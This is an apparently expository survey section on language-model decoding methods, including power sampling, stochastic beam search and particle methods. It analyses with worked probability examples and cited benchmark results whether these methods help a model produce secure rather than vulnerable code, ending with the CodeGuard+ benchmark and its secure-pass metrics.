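Zhang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.6 in seven combinations of a model and a mathematics test. Greedy decoding was more accurate in five, sampling in one, and the two tied in one. Most of the differences were small. The largest on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 1.4 points, in favour of sampling. The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the greedy score by 3.3 points. These results measure accuracy, so they are not evidence that either method is safer in general.

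### Sharpening whole completions

A low temperature sharpens one token choice at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose sharpening the probabilities of whole completions instead. Their power distribution raises the probability of each completion to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}.$$

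Karan and Du show that this differs from sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, though they say people often assume the two are the same. In their example, a completion has two tokens, each either a or b. The probabilities are 0 for aa, 0.40 for ab, and 0.25 each for ba and bb. These add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but the missing 0.10 does not affect the comparison between the opening tokens. With $\alpha = 2$, the two opening tokens have the following weights.

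| Method | Weight of a | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.40² = 0.160 | (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250 |
| Power distribution | 0² + 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 |

Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of the completions that begin with each token and then squares the total, which gives b the higher probability. The power distribution squares the probability of each completion before adding, which gives the higher probability to a, the token that leads to the most probable completion. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), a later paper with the same main title, shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for completions of two tokens.

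Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a single factor. At each step, the power distribution equals the low-temperature distribution with every token's weight multiplied by

$$\zeta(v) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, h, v)^\alpha,$$

where $h$ is the prefix so far and the sum covers every possible continuation $z$ after token $v$. The factor is large when a token leads to one very probable continuation and small when it leads to many improbable ones. In Tree 1 with $\alpha = 2$, it is 0.92 for the safe opening and 0.50 for each vulnerable one. Beam search uses no such factor.

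The following table shows both methods applied to the two trees. This assumes that the broken opening in Tree 1 leads to only one completion, and that the leftover probability of each main ending belongs to a single completion.

| Chance that one draw is safe | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 25% | 40% |
| Temperature 1/2 | 22% | 31% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 33% | 21% |
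| Temperature 1/4 | 14% | 16% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 53% | 4% |

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports the same contrast for another two-token example. Answers that begin with the more uncertain token have a total probability of 0.213 under its power distribution with $\alpha = 2$, and 0.308 at temperature 1/2. The safe opening in Tree 2 has the same probabilities to three decimals.

As $\alpha$ grows, the power distribution concentrates on the mode, which is safe in Tree 1 and vulnerable in Tree 2. Sharpening whole completions can therefore fix a search error, but it makes a model error worse.

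### Pivotal tokens

Karan and Du expect their method to help with reasoning because of pivotal tokens, the few tokens that largely determine whether an answer is correct. A model may assign a higher probability to a wrong token with many mediocre continuations than to a right token with a single good one.

They work out when the power distribution corrects this. Suppose one token has probability $\varepsilon$, all of it on one continuation, and another has a higher probability $\varepsilon'$, spread evenly over $N$ continuations. A low temperature always favours the second token. The power distribution favours the first whenever

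$$\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{1-1/\alpha}}.$$

Karan and Du call the first token a positive pivotal token, but the condition depends only on probability, not on which continuation is correct. In the unsubscribe page, the quotation mark and the question mark are pivotal for security. If programmers write the secure version in 16 equally common ways with a total probability of 0.40, and the insecure version in only one way, the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$ makes the insecure version more likely than the secure one when its original probability exceeds 0.05.

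There is good evidence that some positions in a text matter far more than others. Zhou and colleagues looked for these pivotal positions by marking where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. They cut answers to MATH-500 problems at some of these places, and at others where uncertainty barely rises, then sampled the rest again 16 times from each cut. The share of different final answers among the 16 was 63% after cuts at sudden rises and 47% after the other cuts.

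Zhang and colleagues found an even stronger effect by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They let the base model write but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This affected about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

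They then kept this opening and used the base model's top-ranked token at the later disagreements, but accuracy rose only to 14.7%. So most of the later improvement came from tokens that greedy decoding of the base model would not have chosen. If the choice between secure and insecure code works similarly, changing a few tokens could make a program safe, but the model's ranking may not show which tokens to use.

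### Sampling from the power distribution

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because the sum in its denominator covers every possible completion. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only ratios of probabilities are available. Their version works as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature $1/\alpha$.
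2. Pick a random position in the text so far and sample everything after it again.
3. Replace the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha}{p(y)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{r(y \mid y')}{r(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$
where $r(y' \mid y)$ is the probability that step 2 turns $y$ into $y'$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The unknown denominator cancels in step 3. For an average answer of 679 tokens, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

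Karan and Du report that Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, solved 70.6% of MATH-500 using power sampling with $\alpha = 4$, compared with 49.8% using unmodified sampling and 62.8% at temperature 1/4. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the model solved 74.0%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it scored 62.2% with power sampling and 56.1% with reinforcement learning. HumanEval counts a program as correct if it passes unit tests, so these scores do not measure whether the programs were secure.

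A lower temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, it supplies 19.5 of the 29.3 points. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the comparison, averaging eight runs and using $\alpha = 5$ for HumanEval. Their baseline scores were higher and the additional gain from power sampling was smaller:

| HumanEval, % correct | Low temperature (Karan and Du) | Power sampling (Karan and Du) | Low temperature (Zhou) | Power sampling (Zhou) |
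|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 59.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 58.5 | 73.2 | 62.2 | 64.9 |

Zhou and colleagues think that better sampling can recover more. An algorithm that cuts at random positions rarely reconsiders an early decision. If the decision comes at token 20 of 400, only one cut in twenty is early enough to change it. They cut more often where the model's uncertainty rises, which raised the three HumanEval scores to 68.9, 59.9 and 65.6. They also compared their method with best-of-N, which draws several complete answers and returns the one with the best score, here the model's own average log-probability per token. With about the same number of generated tokens, their method beat best-of-N in all six comparisons at ordinary temperature and in five at low temperature.

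Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by estimating the factor $\zeta$ for a few likely tokens from sampled continuations of each. They report that this reduces the waiting time more than tenfold compared with Karan and Du's algorithm.

### Doubts about the power distribution

Other papers from 2026 question whether these methods sample from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that, with a realistic amount of computation, the methods mostly keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. In Ji and colleagues' method, the most probable continuation dominates the estimate of $\zeta$. Talwar and colleagues also examined a particle method, which extends many prefixes by sampling and repeatedly copies or drops them at random according to their weights. They started with 64 prefixes, and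 within 64 tokens of each reset, nearly all the weight was on about eight. The texts that survived to the end descended from only six distinct prefixes.

They compared this with simpler methods, including best-of-N by average log-probability. Another simple method generated 16 texts at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens kept the four most probable and duplicated them. They also trained a model to follow the power distribution directly, which avoids the problems of the approximate samplers. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved, with $\alpha = 4$.

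| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Particle method | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the most probable texts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Model trained on the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, plain best-of-N achieves only about half of the particle method's gain, but keeping the most probable texts achieves nearly all of it. This rule of keeping the most probable texts is close to beam search with blocks of 64 tokens instead of single tokens. If it explains most of the benefit, power sampling shares beam search's weakness when the most probable code is vulnerable.

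Training failed for Qwen2.5-7B because short texts have higher probabilities, so the model began to produce answers that were much too short. Talwar and colleagues observe that the approximate samplers avoid this because they do not reach the power distribution. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same thing in translation, where beam search worked well because it usually missed the most probable output.

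The gains can disappear on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that Karan and Du's algorithm raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.35 to 3.50 points for three base models but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. It also raised the share of AIME answers that stopped without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Their MATH-500 results for Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that power sampling would be less useful than ordinary sampling to someone with a checker that can pick out a correct answer from several attempts. Eight ordinary samples included a correct answer for 408 of the 500 problems, compared with 400 for eight runs of power sampling. Ten problems were solved only by ordinary sampling and two only by power sampling. Power sampling made single answers more reliable, but it did not increase the number of problems solved in eight attempts.

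Sharpening can also make a majority vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma drew eight answers per question and weighted them to match the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$. This scored lower than an equal vote in seven of nine model-test combinations, by up to 18.5 points. In one combination, the weighting raised the average probability of correct answers from 0.433 to 0.464 but raised that of the leading wrong answer more. They explain this with a case like Tree 2, where several moderately probable solutions lead to the correct answer and one very probable solution leads to a wrong one. On their programming test, the weighting helped two models and hurt the third.

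### When the draws are nearly alike

Repeated sampling also needs completions that differ in whether they are safe. The outputs of aligned models, which are trained to follow instructions and human preferences, vary much less than those of base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. If $H$ is the entropy of the completion, a measure of the total uncertainty about it, and $N$ is its length in tokens, the branching factor is $e^{H/N}$. It equals 1 when the model has only one possible output. They found that alignment training reduces the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the text.

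Decoding settings have less effect when the model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested this on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9 with unmodified sampling, where both settings are 1. Each model saw five worked examples and reasoned step by step before answering.

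| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Unmodified sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (aligned) | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (aligned) | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

The paper summarises this drop as under 10% for aligned models and up to 31% for base models. But one of its three aligned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a drop of nearly 20%, so the summary describes only a tendency. Each aligned model was still less sensitive than the base model of the same size.

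Extra draws help little when the model puts nearly all its probability on vulnerable code. If training raised the vulnerable share in Tree 2 from 0.60 to 0.99, five draws would include a safe program only 5% of the time. If training moved the probability to safe code instead, the first draw would nearly always be safe.

A low branching factor alone does not show that a prompt is in either of these situations, because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, where 99 are certain and one is a choice between a vulnerable and a safe version with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its branching factor is 1.007, lower than that of any model in the study, yet five draws would include at least one safe program 92% of the time. To learn whether resampling can help with a particular prompt, a developer has to draw several completions and count the safe ones.

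## Search that keeps several candidates but draws them at random

Beam search compares several prefixes at every step but keeps the same ones on every run. Independent sampling can reach any completion, but it follows one prefix at a time. Several methods combine the two by maintaining a set of prefixes and choosing at random which to keep. They can keep a safe prefix that beam search would drop. They still have to return one program, and the rule for choosing it matters as much as the random pruning.

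### Beam sampling

Beam sampling extends every kept prefix, as beam search does, but then draws $B$ of the results at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of taking the $B$ most probable. It draws without replacement, removing each chosen prefix and rescaling the remaining probabilities before the next draw, so no prefix is kept twice. Fu and colleagues added security constraints to a search of this kind.

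In Tree 1, the openings A1, A2, B and C have probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and only B leads to safe code. Ordinary beam search of width 2 never keeps B. Two random draws can pick B first, or pick it second after any of the others, so they keep it with probability

$$0.25 + 0.35\cdot\frac{0.25}{0.65} + 0.30\cdot\frac{0.25}{0.70} + 0.10\cdot\frac{0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.52.$$

If the search then returns the most probable of all the endings, it returns the safe program in every run that kept B, because that program's probability, 0.24, is higher than that of any other completion. One random step therefore raises the success rate from 0% to 52%.

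However, beam sampling is weakened by repeating the draw at every step. If the endings in Tree 1 also go through a random draw of two, and C has only one ending, a safe program is among the final pair in only 42% of runs, compared with 44% for two independent samples. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) explain in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that an improbable prefix has to be drawn again at each step, so it reaches the end much less often than expected from its probability.

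The effect grows with length. Suppose a vulnerable opening has probability 0.75, a safe one has 0.25, and every later token has two equally likely values. A beam of width 2 starts with both openings. It then draws two of four prefixes, whose probabilities are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, and loses the safe version with probability 0.45. If both versions survive, the next step carries the same risk. After ten steps, the beam contains a safe program about 7% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent samples.

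### Stochastic beam search

Kool and colleagues fix this by making the random choice once and carrying it forward. Their method, stochastic beam search, relies on Gumbel noise, which is $-\log(-\log U)$ where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If we add independent Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each option, the option with the highest total is an ordinary random draw, and the options with the $k$ highest totals are $k$ draws without replacement.

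Adding noise to every possible program would be impossible, but the method doesn't need to. The highest noisy score among all programs that begin with a given prefix follows the same distribution as the prefix's own log-probability plus Gumbel noise. The search can therefore draw the prefix's score first and divide it among the continuations later:

1. Give the empty prefix a random score.
2. Extend each kept prefix by every token, and add fresh noise to the log-probability of each extension.
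3. Shift the scores of the extensions so that the highest one equals the score $G$ of the prefix they came from.
4. Keep the $k$ extensions with the highest scores overall, and repeat until the programs end.

If $G'$ is an extension's score before the shift and $Z$ is the highest such score among the extensions of the same prefix, the shifted score is

$$\tilde{G}' = -\log\left(e^{-G} - e^{-Z} + e^{-G'}\right).$$

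Suppose the noise in Tree 1 is 0.2 for A1, −0.5 for A2, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C. The noisy scores are −0.85, −1.70, −0.49 and −2.00, and the shift does not change their order, so the search keeps B and A1. One of B's endings then gets B's score. That score was the highest at the first step and remains the highest at the second, so a safe program is certain to survive. A1 might not survive, because a second ending of B could take its place. Kool and colleagues call this a "soft commitment" to a prefix.

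The first step keeps B just as often as beam sampling does, but fewer runs lose it afterwards:

| Tree 1, two candidates | Safe opening kept | Safe program in the final pair |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0% | 0% |
| Beam sampling | 52% | 42% |
| Two independent samples | 44% | 44% |
| Stochastic beam search | 52% | 47% |

Stochastic beam search does better than independent sampling here because it never draws the same program twice. The advantage shrinks when programs are long. In the example with ten two-way choices, no program is probable enough for repeats to matter, so both methods find a safe one about 44% of the time. Two different texts may also contain the same flaw, as with the drafts that differ only in whether a variable is named `cur` or `cursor`.

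Kool and colleagues tested the method by translating 3,003 English sentences into French, generating 5, 10 or 20 translations of each. At the same level of diversity, its average and best BLEU scores were higher than those of the alternatives they compared. At temperatures below 0.5, its best translation of each sentence scored about as well as the best one from beam search. Ordinary sampling had a higher average score but less diversity, and Kool and colleagues suggest this may be because it drew the same good translations repeatedly. Getting the best score in practice requires someone who can recognise the best translation, just as repeated sampling of code requires a checker.

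### Choosing one program at the end

In Tree 2, the main vulnerable program has probability 0.54, a less common vulnerable one has 0.06, and the two safe spellings have 0.20 each. There are only two openings, so a beam of width 2 keeps both, and random pruning affects only the endings. The main vulnerable program survives a draw of two with probability 0.84. If the method then returns the most probable survivor, it returns that program whenever it is present, so the result is safe in only 16% of runs, compared with 40% for a single ordinary sample.

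The following table applies stochastic beam search with two candidates to both trees, using three ways to choose the final program.

| Final choice | Safe in Tree 1 | Safe in Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable survivor | 46% | 16% |
| Survivor with the highest noisy score | 25% | 40% |
| Any survivor that a perfect checker accepts | 47% | 90% |

Choosing the candidate with the highest noisy score is the same as taking one ordinary sample, so the result is safe with probability $q$, the safe mass. Choosing the most probable candidate is better in Tree 1, where the most probable program is safe, and worse in Tree 2, where it is vulnerable. Random pruning can therefore correct a search error even when the final choice is deterministic, but correcting a model error also requires the final choice to be random or checked.

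If the most probable candidate is chosen at the end, widening the beam from two candidates to three lowers Tree 2's safe rate from 16% to 2.5%, because the main vulnerable program is absent from the three candidates only 2.5% of the time. If a perfect checker makes the choice, extra candidates can only help. Two distinct candidates include a safe program much more often than two independent samples, which include one 64% of the time.

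### Particle methods

Beam sampling and stochastic beam search draw prefixes according to the model's own probabilities. Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, can aim at a different distribution, such as one that favours prefixes with a high score from a second model. A particle is a prefix with a weight attached. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the procedure in three steps:

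1. Extend each of the $N$ particles by sampling from a proposal distribution, which is often the language model itself.
2. Reweight each particle to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target distribution.
3. Resample if the weights have become too uneven. This means drawing $N$ particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, then making all the weights equal again.

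If $\gamma_t$ is the target's score for a prefix of $t$ tokens and $r$ is the proposal, step 2 multiplies the weight by

$$\frac{\gamma_t(y_{1:t})}{\gamma_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})\; r(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})},$$

a factor that *Sampling for Quality* (2026) gives in this form. If the target and the proposal are both the language model, this factor is always 1, the weights stay equal, and the method is the same as drawing $N$ independent samples. A particle method therefore gains nothing on Tree 1 or Tree 2 until something other than the model's ordinary probabilities sets the weights.

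The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i^2},$$

where the weights $W_i$ sum to one. It equals $N$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. With four particles weighted 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the effective sample size is 1.08. Four independent draws from these weights would produce four copies of the same prefix 85% of the time.

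Resampling in this way can also lose a good prefix by chance. A prefix with a quarter of the weight has a 32% chance of not being picked in four independent draws. Many implementations reduce this risk with systematic resampling, which lays the weights end to end and selects particles at evenly spaced points after a single random shift. With four points, it selects that prefix exactly once.

### Comparisons with beam search on mathematics problems

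*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a particle method to solve mathematics problems. A process reward model, a second model trained to judge unfinished solutions, scores each particle after every reasoning step. The method then resamples the particles so that higher-scoring ones tend to get more copies.

They argue for randomness because the reward model's scores can be wrong. A search for the highest-scoring solution treats the scores as exact, so it can settle on an answer that the reward model overrates. Random resampling makes more copies of a high-scoring prefix but usually keeps some others. This resembles the argument about vulnerable code, except that beam search in these experiments keeps the prefixes with the highest reward scores, whereas in the earlier sections it keeps those with the highest probabilities under the language model.

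Puri and colleagues tested four small models with a budget of 64 solutions per problem and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They ran several separate beam searches in parallel rather than plain beam search, because earlier work had found this better at budgets above 16. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Best-of-N | Parallel beam search | Particle method |
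|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The particle method solved the most problems with every model, but its lead over parallel beam search was much smaller for the two models specialised in mathematics. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it solved only one or two more than parallel beam search. Puri and colleagues report that it needed 4 to 16 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. With the Llama 8B model, for example, 8 particles matched parallel beam search with a budget of 128.

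They point out that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. That comparison leaves out the reward model, which is more than four times the size of the model it guided.

These tests measure whether the final answer is correct, not whether the output is safe. A reward model trained on mathematics would not detect an SQL injection.

### Committing too early

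Particle methods can settle on one line of reasoning too soon, just as beam search can. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this premature exploitation and traces it to overconfident reward models. The first steps of a solution are weak evidence of whether it will succeed, so their scores should be similar. But Giannone and colleagues found that partial solutions 1,000 tokens long scored too high for how often they turned out correct. When the reward model is overconfident, a few particles take most of the weight, and resampling replaces the rest with copies of them. In their experiments, runs with a larger effective sample size tended to solve more problems.

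Their main remedy, entropic annealing, makes the resampling probabilities more equal when the effective sample size is low. A particle with score $s_i$ is resampled with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, and a smaller $\beta$ brings the probabilities closer together. Early in a solution, $\beta$ is about $\mathrm{ESS}/N$. For the four weights above, that gives $\beta = 0.27$, which reduces the largest weight from 0.96 to 0.52 and raises the effective sample size from 1.08 to 2.9. In the experiments, they apply this only in the first half of a solution, and only when the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles.

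The other remedy, look-ahead modulation, generates one trial step from each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by the step's score, and then discards the step. This addresses the weakness that makes beam search fail in Tree 1, where B looks unpromising until the search reaches its ending.

Giannone and colleagues also compared the plain particle method with ordinary beam search, using reward scores in both. They used 128 problems from each of four test sets and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two of the sets.

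| Model and test | Beam search | Plain particle method | With entropic annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.3 | 22.5 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath | 32.2 | 34.2 | 35.9 |

The plain particle method beat beam search in four of the eight combinations of model and test and lost in the other four, mostly by small margins. With annealing, which Giannone and colleagues used to stop the resampling from collapsing, it won in seven. Without annealing, random resampling was therefore not reliably better than deterministic pruning.

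The benefit of annealing also varied. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 26.6% to 38.9% with a limit of 12,000 tokens per solution, but with a limit of 4,000 tokens, annealing scored slightly below the plain method (18.9% against 20.0%). Giannone and colleagues write that annealing helps most with few particles, but their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024 show the opposite. Annealing solved 3% of problems with two or four particles, against 6% for the plain method, and 20% with sixteen particles, against 10%. The test has only 30 problems, so either difference could be due to chance.

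They acknowledge that annealing cannot correct a reward model that is consistently wrong. For code, that would be a model that scores the pasted database command above the safe version at every step. Keeping more variety would delay the loss of the safe version, but the vulnerable one would still score higher when the method chose its final answer.

To restore variety, *Sampling for Quality* proposes a change to each particle after resampling and accepts or rejects the change with a Metropolis–Hastings step, so copies of the same prefix can become different again. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) is also designed to preserve diversity.

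### Pruning at random without making copies

Drawing without replacement avoids copies. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, use it to estimate the total probability of all texts that match a given pattern after a fixed transformation. Deterministic pruning discards the same prefixes every time, so its total is always too low by an unknown amount. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead draw the surviving prefixes at random and divide each one's weight by its chance of surviving.

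If we apply this rule to the draw in Tree 1, B counts as 0.25/0.52, or about 0.48, in the 52% of runs where it survives, and as zero in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.25, which is correct, whereas beam search of width 2 would always count it as zero.

Random pruning can be much faster than deterministic pruning. In a test that translated DNA sequences into amino acids, deterministic pruning exceeded a five-minute limit at position 13, while random pruning reached position 200 in about five seconds. Random pruning also gave more precise estimates on DNA than particle methods that resample with replacement, for the same maximum number of particles. The study measured the accuracy of probability estimates, not whether this kind of pruning would lead to better or safer programs.

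### Power sampling with particles

A particle method can also aim at the power distribution, which sharpens the probabilities of whole completions. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, do this without a reward model. They extend 64 particles by sampling, and each new token $v$ multiplies the particle's weight by $p(v)^\alpha / r(v)$, where $p$ is the model's probability and $r$ is the proposal's. They prove that sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ is the best proposal among those that do not look ahead. The factor then becomes

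$$\sum_{v} p(v)^\alpha,$$

which depends on the prefix but not on the token drawn. It is large when the model is confident about the next token.

In both trees only one token follows the opening, so this factor equals the correction $\zeta$ from the previous section. With enough particles, the weights turn low-temperature sampling into sampling from the power distribution. With $\alpha = 2$, this raises the safe share from 22% to 33% in Tree 1 and lowers it from 31% to 21% in Tree 2.

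Azizi and colleagues check the weights every 64 tokens and resample when the effective sample size is below half the number of particles. They raise $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens to prevent an early collapse. At the end, they return one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, with running times relative to unmodified sampling on MATH-500.

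| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 49.8% | 64.0% | 1.0 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8% | 72.0% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-64, by log-probability | 67.0% | 65.9% | |
| Karan and Du's algorithm | 70.6% | 76.2% | 28.3 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 78.1% | 1.6 |

Power-SMC was the most accurate training-free method in 13 of 16 combinations of four models and four tests. Resampling accounts for part of the gain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, accuracy was 76.2% with resampling and 72.6% without it. Starting at the full value of $\alpha$ reduced accuracy to 74.0%.

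The paper also reports that Power-SMC scored 22 points higher on HumanEval than a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison is less convincing because the two scores may come from different test conditions. Azizi and colleagues give the trained model the same score as Karan and Du's paper does, 56.1%, but their score for Karan and Du's own algorithm is 14 points higher than in that paper.

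Power-SMC makes its final choice at random, but it draws from the sharpened distribution, so the randomness alone does not correct a model error. With $\alpha = 4$ and enough particles, it would return a safe completion in Tree 2 only 4% of the time. HumanEval does not test whether completions are safe.

### Cost and memory

For the same number of candidates, random pruning requires about as much computation from the language model as independent sampling. Kool and colleagues say stochastic beam search takes as much computation as ordinary sampling, plus the work of managing the beam. Puri and colleagues say generation in their particle method also takes about as much as ordinary sampling, provided that copies of a prefix share stored results, but the reward model adds more computation.

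Giannone and colleagues timed several methods on the AIME 2024 problems with one graphics processor and a budget of 32 candidates. The times below are relative to best-of-N, which generates each solution independently.

| Method | Relative time |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.0 |
| Beam search | 1.6 |
| Plain particle method | 1.7 |
| With entropic annealing | 2.3 |
| With annealing and look-ahead | 2.6 |

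With 8 candidates, the plain particle method and beam search both took about 1.2 times as long as best-of-N. Beam search takes nearly as long as the particle method, so most of the particle method's extra time is not due to randomness.

Power-SMC's running time of 1.6 is low because the processor extends all 64 particles at once. The method still computes about 64 times as many tokens as a single sample, and a busy server would have less spare capacity for this extra work.

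Memory is another limit, because the model stores intermediate results for every prefix it is extending. Copying all these results during resampling could briefly require space for 128 prefixes instead of 64. Azizi and colleagues found that only about 14 different prefixes usually survive a resampling step, so they store each one once until its copies diverge. With this method, peak memory for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.4 GB, 2.9 GB more than for a single sample.

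Having few surviving prefixes saves memory but leaves a checker with less to choose from. Talwar and colleagues found that 64 finished texts from a particle method descended from only six prefixes. If all six already contained code that pastes the email address into the database command, all 64 programs would be vulnerable. With independent sampling, that part of the code would be drawn separately for each program. A developer could also generate independent samples one at a time and stop at the first program the checker accepts, whereas a particle method has to extend its candidates together.

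## The secure-code experiment behind the argument

Most tests of the search methods described above used mathematics problems, and none checked code for security flaws. Fu and colleagues checked for them in a 2024 experiment and concluded that models write more secure code with sampling than with deterministic decoding. They tested GPT-4 and seven open models with 2.7 to 34 billion parameters, all much weaker than the models of 2026. Six were ordinary models: CodeGen, StarCoder2, CodeGemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama. The seventh was SVEN, a version of CodeGen defended by prefix tuning, which trains a short series of vectors that go in front of the prompt and steer the model towards secure code.

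### The benchmark

Fu and colleagues built a benchmark called CodeGuard+, with 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python. Each prompt is an unfinished program that is easy to complete with a known type of flaw. The prompts cover 34 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The Copilot study by Pearce's team supplied 31 of the prompts, and the other 60 came from SecurityEval, a similar collection.

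Neither collection had unit tests, so researchers using them could check whether a program was secure but not whether it worked. Fu and colleagues wrote the missing tests and changed the prompts to make testing possible. The original unsubscribe prompt, for example, didn't define unsubscribing, and its program connected to a database server. The new one instructs the model to delete the address and uses a local database file. Some tests inspect a database or file after the program runs, others compare its printed output with the right answer, and others check only that the program calls a suitable function with the right arguments.

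At least one of these changes also gives the model a hint about security. In one prompt, the task is to write a web page that returns whichever image the visitor requests. The old version imported the function `send_file`, which can let a visitor fetch files from outside the image folder. The new version imports a safe alternative, `send_from_directory`, so every model receives the name of the safe function in its prompt.

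### The two scores

Earlier work on SVEN measured security by removing duplicates and programs that did not compile, then taking the share of the remaining programs that were secure. Fu and colleagues object that this overstates how secure a model's code is. A model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once scores 50%, although a developer would receive secure code only one time in ten. A useless program can also count as secure. When SVEN had to complete a page that pings a web address, it once wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerability because they don't run.

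They propose two replacements. For each prompt $x$, suppose that the model writes $n$ programs, that $n_p$ of them pass the unit tests, and that $sp$ of them both pass the tests and are secure. The scores are

$$\text{secure-pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-sp}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

and

$$\text{secure@}k_{\text{pass}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n_p-sp}{k}}{\binom{n_p}{k}}\right],$$

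where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all prompts. The fraction in the upper formula is the chance that $k$ programs, picked at random from the $n$ without repeats, include none that is both correct and secure. The lower formula does the same but picks only from the programs that pass the tests.

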